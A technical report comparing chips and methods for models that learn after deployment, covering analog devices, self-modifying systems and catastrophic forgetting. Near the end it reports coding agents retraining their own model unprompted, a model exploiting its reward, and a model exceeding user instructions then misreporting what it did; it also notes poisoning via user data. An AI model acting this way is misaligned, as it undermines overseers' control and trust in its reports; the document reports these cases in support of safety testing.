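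The simulated hardware was about 5 percentage points less accurate than software on a sequence of digit tasks when its middle layer had 100 units, and about 2.5 points less accurate with 256 units. Based on its power use during prediction, the design is 29 times as energy-efficient as a digital version of the same network. Its power use rises by about 17% during training, from 48.6 to 57.0 milliwatts. Its estimated lifetime of 12.2 years assumes that each device survives a billion writes, ten times the top of the range that Mannocci and colleagues give for resistive memory.

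Other published energy figures have a similar gap. The TEXEL chip, described in *A neuromorphic processor with on-chip learning for beyond-CMOS device integration*, has learning circuits, but its designers turned them off for the paper's power measurements.

Magnetic memory avoids most of the wear problem, but complete learning systems based on it are also at an early stage. In *On-Device Continual Learning with STT-Assisted-SOT MRAM based In-Memory Computing*, Zhang, Sridharan and colleagues made one device that stores four bits, then used its measured properties to simulate a full system. The design keeps a trained image network frozen and adds a small side network for each new task. Only about 5% of the weights are trained, so only the memory holding them needs the extra circuits for a backward pass. Learning a new task doesn't overwrite old ones because each has its own side network,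 but the system needs more storage with every task.

Their accuracy tests also show the limits of training only the last layer, as STELLAR and the Loihi 2 system do. In classifying car models, training the last layer alone gave 48.4% accuracy, while the side network reached 84.9% using 8-bit arithmetic. For aircraft, the figures were 43.4% and 77.8%. For flowers and pets, where the frozen features already worked well, the side network added less than 4 percentage points. A chip that can train only a network's last layer may therefore do well on familiar kinds of object and poorly on tasks that depend on finer details.

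### Conventional devices can learn too

Software can make a large difference on ordinary hardware. In *Orion*, Li, Dutt and Liu (2026) studied continual learning on an edge server and on small computers with GPUs, including one on a wheeled robot. Memory capacity was the main obstacle in their tests. Training with small batches took more than 2,000 seconds in two of three scenarios. Batches of 256 cut the time to less than 200 seconds but used more than 6 GB of memory, and many such devices have only 4 to 8 GB.

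Rehearsal competes for the same memory because it stores old examples. Storing up to about 1,000 examples greatly reduced forgetting, but storing more than 10,000 made almost no further difference, and storing 100,000 pushed memory use to about 9 GB. Adding two standard methods for reducing forgetting to rehearsal also raised the training time in one scenario from 73 to 215 seconds.

Their system, Orion, adjusts these settings while the device learns. After each new body of data, it calculates a score that rises if the device is learning badly, forgetting or training slowly, and falls as memory fills up. Orion uses larger batches or stores more examples when the score is high, and cuts back when it is low. It trained 12 times faster on average than other approaches that run during learning. Its learning and retention were less than 10% below those of the best settings found by exhaustive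 search.

That speed-up is larger than the 1.6 to 4.2 times that Loihi 2 gained over the Orin with the same method. The tests are too different to rank the two approaches, but designers can clearly still gain a lot from conventional hardware, because much of the delay in these systems comes from using it inefficiently.

Conventional chips can also use very little power. Guedes and colleagues estimate that their wearable chip uses 33.3 milliwatts when it updates class averages, while Loihi 2 drew about 150 milliwatts during its learning step. Loihi 2 was doing a different and probably harder task, so these figures don't show that the wearable chip uses less energy for the same learning. They do suggest that the Orin, which draws 5.8 watts when idle, is far from the best a conventional design could do. A specialised digital chip running the same prototype method would be a tougher comparison.

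### How far these chips are from a language model

None of these experimental chips has trained a language model. The number of weights they change is far too small.

| System | What existed in hardware | Weights that could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing on Loihi 2 | The complete learning loop and the simulated task | 144 |
| STELLAR | A chip with one layer that learns | 1,000 |
| M2RU | None, only a simulated circuit | 13,800 |
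| Prototypes on Loihi 2 | Prediction and one-time writing of prototypes | 384,000 |
| Walking robot | A chip that multiplies and adjusts its weights | Up to about 4 million |
| LoRA adapter in the earlier example | Conventional GPU | 80 million |
| Llama 3 8B | Conventional GPUs | 8 billion |

The robot's figure assumes that the chip uses all 8 million devices, two for each weight. Even then, a single user's adapter has about 20 times as many trainable weights, and the full language model has about 2,000 times as many.

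Building a larger version of Loihi 2 would be expensive because SRAM takes up a lot of space. The prototype network stored its 384,000 weights on 38 cores, using about half of their memory for connections. If that memory were full, a chip with all 128 cores could hold about 2.6 million weights that learn, so 8 billion would need roughly 3,000 chips. A single H200 GPU can hold the full training state of a model that size because it uses separate memory chips that store far more data. Memristors are much smaller than SRAM cells, which is a good reason to keep working on them despite their uneven behaviour.

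The Loihi 2 results also can't be extrapolated directly to large models. When a GPU updates an 8-billion-weight model from one token, the delay comes from memory traffic rather than from starting tiny jobs, so a chip that learned in place could in principle have a large advantage.

Loihi 2's energy advantage over a GPU would depend on how many tokens the GPU processes at once. Loihi 2 used about 20 picojoules above idle for each operation (one multiplication plus one addition). By Vartziotis and colleagues' figures, an H100 GPU uses about 1 picojoule for the same arithmetic and about 190 to fetch the 16-bit weight. If the GPU uses each weight only once, Loihi 2 needs nearly ten times less energy per operation. If the GPU uses each weight for ten tokens, the two are about equal, and with larger batches the GPU needs less. This is a rough comparison between different kinds of chip, and it leaves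 out some of the GPU's overheads. But it suggests that a neuromorphic chip would save energy mainly for a model that must learn from every token as it arrives, and that a GPU would remain better for learning from a thousand tokens at a time.

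## What can a system that modifies itself do on each kind of machine?

The chips in the last comparison all follow learning rules that their designers fixed in advance. Some systems instead choose their own training data, and others rewrite the program around a model whose weights stay frozen. To experiment in these ways, a system needs to be able to write new values into memory, copies to test changes on, and a way to discard changes that fail.

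### A matrix that rewrites itself

In test-time training, fixed slow weights control how the fast weights change. A self-referential network has no such division, because the weights that change also determine how they change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples: a 1992 thought experiment by Jürgen Schmidhuber and a 2022 design by Kazuki Irie and colleagues.

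In the 2022 design, a matrix W multiplies each input and produces an output, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. It then multiplies its own key and query. Leaving out some scaling functions, the update is

W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

If k has length 1 and β is 1, the new matrix maps k to Wk + (Wq − Wk) = Wq, which is the old matrix's output for q. Since W also produced k, q and β, each update affects the next one. The update formula never changes, though, so the system is still learning by a fixed rule.

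A GPU can run this rule only inefficiently, because each key depends on the matrix left by the previous token, which prevents processing tokens in large chunks. A crossbar suits the rule better in principle, because Gokmen and Vlasov's coincident pulses can apply this kind of update to a whole array at once. But uneven update steps would distort later keys and learning rates as well as the stored content, so errors could compound.

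### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, a system in which a language model writes material for its own training. The model reads a passage and writes a list of some of its implications, called a self-edit. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model's accuracy is the reward for that self-edit.

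In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tried every self-edit three times with different random seeds, which made 750 trials. It kept the best self-edit for each passage and trained the model to write similar ones.

After two rounds, the researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights on 200 new passages and 974 questions:

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
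|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the self-edits account for nearly all of the improvement. The lead over GPT-4.1 in the single-passage test is only about seven questions. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When the model was asked to rewrite each passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% without reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds of it.

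In a second experiment, a 1-billion-weight model chose its own learning rate, number of training passes and data transformations for visual puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, all selected because a human-designed training set-up could solve them. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to configure its own training, but it gives little evidence about harder puzzles.

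SEAL still forgets. Over eight self-edits in a row, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, although it didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each self-edit and rejects or scales down those that would cause too much forgetting.

Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 takes about six hours on two H100s. The system can't simply reuse old trials in later rounds, because the value of a self-edit depends on the weights the model had at the time.

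Memory traffic probably accounts for a small part of the time each SEAL trial takes. Suppose a self-edit consists of 20 short documents. With the researchers' best settings for single passages, training goes through them ten times, one document per update, making 200 updates. Each update reads 14 GB of frozen weights twice, which takes an H100 about 8 milliseconds. All 200 updates therefore spend 1.7 seconds reading weights, or around 5% of a trial. The rest of the time is presumably spent starting programs and generating and grading answers. A chip that never had to fetch its weights would therefore speed up SEAL only slightly.

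SEAL's designers gave it a training loop. But *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security firm Irregular, found that coding agents with access to training tools sometimes retrained the model they ran on without being told to.

### An agent that rewrites its code

Schmidhuber also proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

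Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. In each iteration:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
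4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The original agent solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50%. Helpful changes included an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that tried a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

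The system selected the best agent partly by its score on these tasks, so 50% may be a little too high. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages that played no part in the selection, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, while the original scored 14.2%. The new code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

Keeping old versions made a large difference. At iterations 4 and 56, agents in the winning line scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvements harder. Progress also levelled off early when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the new agents had become better at modifying code as well as at solving the test problems.

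A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Two iterations run at a time, and each takes around eight hours. Much of that time probably goes to testing, since an agent that passes a first check of 10 tasks has to attempt at least 50 more. Changing the code uses almost no memory or bandwidth. Every agent uses the same frozen weights, so no agent needs weights of its own, and a GPU can process requests from many agents in one batch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they left this out partly because it would take so much computation.

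Later systems change more of the process than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can't alter how it selects parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 Hyperagents system makes the modification procedure editable and has improved performance in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

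### Reading, writing, copying and undoing

SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine both work by trial and error, so they depend on four basic operations:

| Operation | Digital memory | Analog devices | Weights fixed in wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Exact | Approximate | Exact |
| Write | Exact | Approximate | Impossible |
| Copy to another machine | Exact | Approximate | Only by manufacturing another chip |
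| Undo | Restore a checkpoint | Reprogram towards saved values | Nothing to undo |

A machine must store its weights digitally to copy them exactly, but it doesn't have to keep memory and processing apart. Loihi 2, for example, has digital memory (SRAM) right beside the circuits that use it.

On the example GPU, copying an 8-billion-weight model (16 GB) takes about 4 milliseconds, and copying a 160 MB adapter takes 0.04 milliseconds. SEAL can undo a trial even faster, by discarding the adapter. All 750 trials then start from exactly the same model, so differences in their results come from the self-edits and from chance in training and testing.

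Approximate copies make it much harder to tell whether a change helped. Suppose that copying a model to another analog array shifts its accuracy at random, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that a modification improves accuracy by half a point. Testing n copies with the modification and n without it gives a difference with a standard error of

2√(2/n) percentage points

Reducing the uncertainty to a quarter of a point takes 128 copies of each version. With digital weights, one copy of each is enough, and a longer test reduces the remaining uncertainty.

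An analog system could avoid copying by testing the same array before and after a change. It would then need to reverse the changes that failed, but opposite pulses don't cancel exactly, so reversing hundreds of pulses could leave a sizeable error.

The system could instead keep a digital record of every weight and reprogram the devices from it. If setting and checking each device took a microsecond, restoring a 4,096-by-4,096 array one device at a time would take 17 seconds. Doing this after each of SEAL's 750 trials would take about three and a half hours, even if all the arrays were restored in parallel. Each restore would also wear the devices. A device that can withstand 100,000 full rewrites would last for about 130 rounds of 750 trials, not counting wear from the learning pulses.

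The digital record would need separate memory, but the machine would use it only when saving or restoring. The frequent calculations would stay in the array. An analog device that learned continuously by a fixed rule might rarely need the record.

### Knowledge that dies with its device

The weights of an ordinary model work on any computer that can run its program. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) links this to the instruction set, an agreed list of operations that give the same results on every compatible processor, however its circuits work. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton called such knowledge immortal because it survives the destruction of any one machine. In what he called mortal computation, the weights learned on a machine "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" and become useless when the hardware fails.

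A network's knowledge becomes mortal, meaning that it is lost with the device, when the network learns to use that device's physical peculiarities. Manufacturing leaves small differences between analog chips, and *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that learning can work around them. For example, if one memristor conducts too well, training can lower the conductance of its neighbours to compensate. The same adjustment would introduce an error on a chip where that memristor is normal.

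*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that giving up copying is worthwhile because it would save substantial energy and make hardware cheaper to produce. The potential energy saving is largest for a system that learns from one token at a time, because a GPU then uses most of its energy to move data. Real analog systems would achieve only part of this saving. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes an "ADC wall", where converting signals from analog to digital can take more energy and chip area than the analog calculation. A chip could avoid most conversions by keeping signals analog from one layer to the next, but it would still need conversion to read out its results and check its weights.

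Losing the ability to share learning could be a bigger drawback than losing the ability to make backups. In a data centre, thousands of GPUs hold identical weights, process different text and combine their gradients into one update, so each copy learns from the text processed by all the others. Mortal devices can't combine updates this way, because the same weight change would have different effects on different devices.

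A single device that learned from 10,000 tokens per second would take nearly 48 years to process Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens, and a second device would have to start from the beginning. An AI company would be unlikely to train a large model this way even if electricity were free.

Mortal devices can still pass on what they have learned through their outputs. In distillation, a student network trains to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so the two don't need matching weights. *Noisy Machines* (2020) showed that distillation can transfer knowledge from an accurate digital network to a noisy version of it, especially if training also includes noise. This makes the student more tolerant of analog errors and may allow manufacturers to use less precise devices.

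But distillation is much slower than copying. Training an 8-billion-weight student on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 13 hours on the example GPU, not counting the teacher's computation. The student also learns only from the teacher's answers, so it may not pick up abilities that the training examples never use.

Mortality is also a matter of degree. Engineers can already load GPU-trained weights onto analog chips, although the network loses some accuracy and its weights may drift afterwards. STELLAR, the memristor chip that steered a small car, started from such weights and adapted only its last layer. If such a chip breaks, its owner loses only the adaptation and can load the original network onto a replacement. For a home robot, that loss would be tolerable, and the design is probably a good compromise between low energy use and easy copying.

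### Models built into the wiring

Some chips have weights that can never change. In February 2026, the Toronto company Taalas launched HC1, a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Taalas co-founder Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 removes an artificial divide between memory and processing. Bajic reports that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

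A conventional chip would have to fetch all 8 billion weights 17,000 times per second to match this. Even at 3 bits per weight, that would take 51 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than six times what the example GPU has.

HC1 largely eliminates the movement of weights by making them impossible to rewrite, while a GPU, which keeps its memory separate, can rewrite every weight in the same model. This is strong evidence that separate memory is not the general cause of frozen models.

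Fixing the weights permanently also saves space. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on its 815-square-millimetre chip. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, even counting those in all the other circuits. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so a rewritable 3-bit weight in SRAM would need 18 for storage alone.

Bajic says HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternatives, including other specialised chips, while using a tenth of the power and costing a twentieth as much to build. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that it is 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200. These are the company's own figures, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes HC1 as a technology demonstrator.

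The server for HC1 uses 2.5 kilowatts. If all of that power went to one user, each token would take about 0.15 joules. The example GPU uses about 0.86 joules per token just to fetch 16-bit weights, or 0.2 with 4-bit weights. When 64 users share the fetch, it takes only 0.013 joules per token at 16 bits. HC1's energy advantage is therefore clearest when a single user needs very fast answers, and it could be much smaller in a busy service.

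HC1 also gives somewhat worse answers than the same model on a GPU, because it stores weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit formats. Taalas's second-generation chip uses a standard 4-bit format to reduce this loss.

Users can still give the model different text as context, and developers can still add LoRA adapters. Both need rewritable memory, and HC1 doesn't have the stacked high-bandwidth memory that a data-centre GPU uses. At 16 bits per number, the attention cache for a 2,000-token conversation would take 262 MB. Holding it in SRAM would use about 12.6 billion transistors, nearly a quarter of the chip's total. An adapter 1% the size of the model would need another 7.7 billion. Lower precision would shrink both, but on a hardwired chip, a larger adapter would still leave less memory for the conversation.

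The simplest way to add an adapter is to train it on a GPU with a digital copy of the same model and then load it onto the chip. Training on the chip itself would be harder, because ordinary gradient descent sends errors backwards through the frozen weights, which a chip built for inference may not support. The random-nudge method could in principle train an adapter on the chip, because it needs only forward passes.

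A system whose base model has fixed weights can still modify itself in several ways. Every weight update in SEAL's experiments used a LoRA adapter, so a similar system could use a hardwired base model if the chip had enough memory for the adapters. A test-time-training model could have hardwired slow weights and keep its fast weights in SRAM. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs no weight changes, so a hardwired model could generate its agents' code and attempts at tasks. The faster generation might shorten its two-week runs.

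Changing the base model requires a new chip. According to CBINEWS, only two of more than 100 manufacturing layers need to change, and the process takes about two months. Cursor could complete nearly 300 of its five-hour update cycles in that time. Taalas's second chip is meant for models with around 20 billion weights, still far fewer than the trillion in models that data centres now update in seconds.

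The Immutable Tensor Architecture, proposed in 2025, also builds weights into the chip, and *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) considers fixed hardware for large neural networks more generally.

박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to develop systems that use Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs. In such a system, the GPUs could train adapters while the hardwired chips served the base model, provided the base model stayed useful long enough to justify making the chips.

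## If hardware permits learning, why are most deployed models kept fixed?

A data-centre GPU can update an 8-billion-weight model in less than a tenth of a second, and Cursor has released new weights to its users several times a day. Most companies instead release a model, keep its weights fixed for weeks or months, and then replace it.

Tests of continual learning on machines with plenty of computing power can help show whether hardware is the reason most deployed models are kept fixed. If a method causes a model to forget earlier learning even on these machines, faster memory would speed up the training but not prevent the forgetting.

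Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. For each fact, they took one gradient step on a batch of paraphrases. The model's score on a separate benchmark of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with a LoRA adapter. On the example GPU, the full run would take less than a minute, so a shortage of hardware can't explain the drop.

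### How learning one thing damages another

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the old material requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the model satisfies this with both weights at 0.5. New material then requires w₁ = 1. Gradient descent on the new material raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the sum becomes 1.5 and the model gets the old material wrong.

The values w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would have satisfied both requirements. The model had enough capacity, but nothing in the new examples pushed w₂ down.

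Replay, also called rehearsal, supplies the missing push by adding old material to the loss:

L = L_new + λ L_replay

Here λ sets how much the old material counts. In the two-weight example, any positive λ leads to the solution that satisfies both requirements.

Replay also works in much larger models. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that mixed a small amount of the original training data into new text. Models with up to 10 billion weights absorbed the new text with almost no loss on the old. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a 2-billion-weight model trained in stages to manage computing resources.

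But rehearsal requires keeping the old data. The same paper notes that some platforms may not retain it, and *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of storage and privacy risks in regulated settings. Lin and colleagues add that a model has to rehearse more as it gains experience.

### Letting the model write its own revision notes

Language models can get around part of this problem because they can generate text that resembles their training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used such text for replay. In its smallest test, a 2-million-weight model learned four tasks in sequence, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Ordinary training destroyed each old skill as the model learned the next. The model kept all four skills when the training data for each new task included examples it had generated before starting that task.

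They also taught a 1-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. To prevent forgetting, they penalised changes in its predictions on generated text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

In this formula, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token x, and q(x) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

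This penalty almost eliminated the drop in the model's scores on science and general-knowledge tests. It worked equally well with text from another model's training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse, probably because the model was then learning a third kind of material.

Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and found that it couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without that loss. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight, which is between the two.

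The effect of model size on forgetting is less clear. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less when all the models started with the same prediction loss. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, perhaps because the larger models could do more to begin with.

### Protecting the weights that matter

A training program can also restrict which weights change. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for moving important weights:

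L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The program doesn't need the old examples, but it has to store two extra numbers per weight, which takes 32 GB for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits per number.

The penalty is less precise than replay. In the two-weight example, it limits the change in w₁ but still does nothing to lower w₂. As a result, w₁ ends up between 0.5 and 1, and the model gets both the old and the new material partly wrong.

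Lin and colleagues tried to keep new knowledge in separate weights instead. They replaced one of the model's ordinary layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which each token reads only a few. For each new fact, they updated the 500 slots with the highest scores on this formula:

(slot's share of reads in this batch) × log [(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. If every ordinary batch used a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot doesn't change. If no batch used it, the logarithm is about 6.9, so the slot is a good place for new knowledge.

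With sparse memory finetuning, the general-knowledge score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each method used the optimizer that worked best for it, but the sparse method also forgot less when all of them used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models, which also adapted quickly and forgot little.

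This remedy also suits conventional hardware. Each update changes about 512,000 weights, and the numbers in a slot are stored together in memory, so a GPU can fetch them efficiently. The method that best limited forgetting in this test therefore also needed the least memory traffic.

### A side effect of the optimizer

Some forgetting comes from the optimizer. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during training on new text to find out where the forgetting happened. Much of it was in the output embeddings, the last layer, where each token has a row of weights used to compute its score. The damaged rows belonged to tokens that rarely appeared in the new text.

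Adam's step size suggests why. Every training step slightly lowers the scores of tokens that don't appear, and Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.000001 moves almost as far per step as one whose gradient is always 0.01.

Han and colleagues changed one line of the optimizer to stop this. They tested the change in eight settings, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven settings where training was stable, it reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% without making the models learn less. Repairing the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the rows have to be protected during training.

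### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry and tool-use tasks. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. On unrelated tests, the RL versions scored nearly as well as before training, while the supervised versions scored much lower, especially after learning mathematics.

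The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. In a small image experiment, it alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models, it explained 71%.

RL keeps the divergence from the original model small because it trains on answers the model wrote itself, so it mostly makes some existing behaviour more likely. Supervised training can use answers from any source. On the image task, it caused even less forgetting than RL when its correct answers were constructed to be as close as possible to the original model's behaviour.

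But RL needs a reward, and many tasks don't have one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed learning from an expert's examples instead. The model answers a question without seeing the expert's example. A second copy, the teacher, has the example in its prompt, and training moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the teacher's. As in RL, the model trains on its own answers.

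A 7-billion-weight model trained this way learned three skills in sequence and kept each one. With ordinary supervised training, it began to lose each skill when it started the next.

The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training:

| Method | Answers with every detail right | Right answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
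| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as supervised training. The method also depends on the model's ability to use an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with this method than with supervised training, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better.

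In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related method much less stable. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, self-distillation gave 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, a standard RL method. By the end, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% it had before any training, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. A version whose teacher was updated faster to match the student collapsed during the third stage and never recovered. The GRPO model finished better than it started in every category.

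Wang and colleagues think the trouble comes from training on every token. If the teacher's output has an odd pattern, the student copies it many times in a single answer, and a teacher that follows the student then picks it up again. Their method gives the teacher different information from the method Shenfeld and colleagues tested, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but self-distillation isn't safe by default.

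These sequences had three or four tasks. A model that learned from its users would be updated thousands of times, and nobody has shown that any of these remedies still works after that many updates in a large general-purpose model.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network trained for long enough can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition and RL problems in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network. One remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets the least active units in a network.

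Those weren't large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes a similar test at the AI company Zyphra, using transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle, up to 48 times for some models. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

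At first, practice with other languages helped with Vietnamese. Later every model got worse at learning it, and the smaller ones did so sooner. The turning point followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts, and P is the number of non-embedding weights. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models still decline, but later. Training on all eight languages mixed together didn't prevent the decline either.

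For a model with 7 billion such weights, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B is about that size and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, yet developers routinely fine-tune it, so any loss of plasticity must be mild. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the largest model tested.

A private model given 10,000 tokens a day would never get near 9 trillion. But each update in the experiment covered half a million tokens, so 9 trillion tokens is about 17 million updates. If the number of updates matters more than the number of tokens, a GPU making 28 single-token updates per second would reach the same point in a week. The experiments don't show which matters more, an important question for any system designed to learn from every event.

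Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found several warning signs inside the models, including a layer in which more than 95% of the units had become nearly inactive. None of the signs appeared in every model that declined, so the cause is still unclear.

### What would a deployed model learn from?

Every method in these experiments had a source of right answers, rewards or expert examples, which ordinary use rarely provides. Someone who closes a chat window may have got what they needed or given up, and someone who says "thanks" may have accepted a wrong answer. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

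Even Cursor, which can see whether programmers keep an edit, had to correct the reward used to train its Composer model after the model learned to exploit it. A general assistant that answers medical questions and drafts letters has no equally clear measure of success.

Users can also supply bad data on purpose. A malicious instruction to a frozen model normally affects one conversation. If the model learns from its conversations, the effect can persist, and if many people share the weights, it can reach all of them. Giving each user a private adapter would confine the damage to that user, but each user's model would then no longer learn from other users' conversations.

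Private information creates a similar problem. *RADE* (2026), which proposes a design for safer deployed systems, notes that people can recover memorised text from a language model. If an update stores a customer's address in shared weights, the address might appear in someone else's conversation. Replay from generated text doesn't remove this risk, since that text could also contain the address.

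*RADE* argues that developers shouldn't change weights to meet every demand for learning. A system can keep recent facts in a searchable store and reserve weight updates for slower changes. The experiment on natural disasters supports this for facts, because putting the right article in the prompt worked slightly better than the best training method. However, the test always supplied the right article, and a real search won't always find it. Still, a company that can add a document to a database in seconds has much less reason to risk changing the model.

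### Why every new version needs testing

Training a model on one task can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. Hou and colleagues describe tests in which training chat models on a sequence of new tasks weakened their general abilities, their ability to follow instructions and their safety training. They also cite evidence that some of this loss is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly, although a user would still get the wrong answer.

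A developer who changes the weights therefore can't rely on the old version's test results. Rare failures make retesting expensive. If a model does something harmful with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the rate is below p, the developer needs about

n = 3/p

tests without a single failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means 30,000 tests. A model that updated itself after every conversation would be out of date long before anyone finished them.

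Testing can also stop a release altogether. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. It dropped the plan after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

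OpenAI had the finished weights for GPT-6.1 Astra and the machines to serve them, but it held the model back because of how it behaved. The decision would have been the same if OpenAI's servers had been able to change those weights instantly. A system that updated itself in use would need a similar check on its behavior after every significant change. Astra wasn't a continual-learning system, so its case isn't evidence about forgetting.

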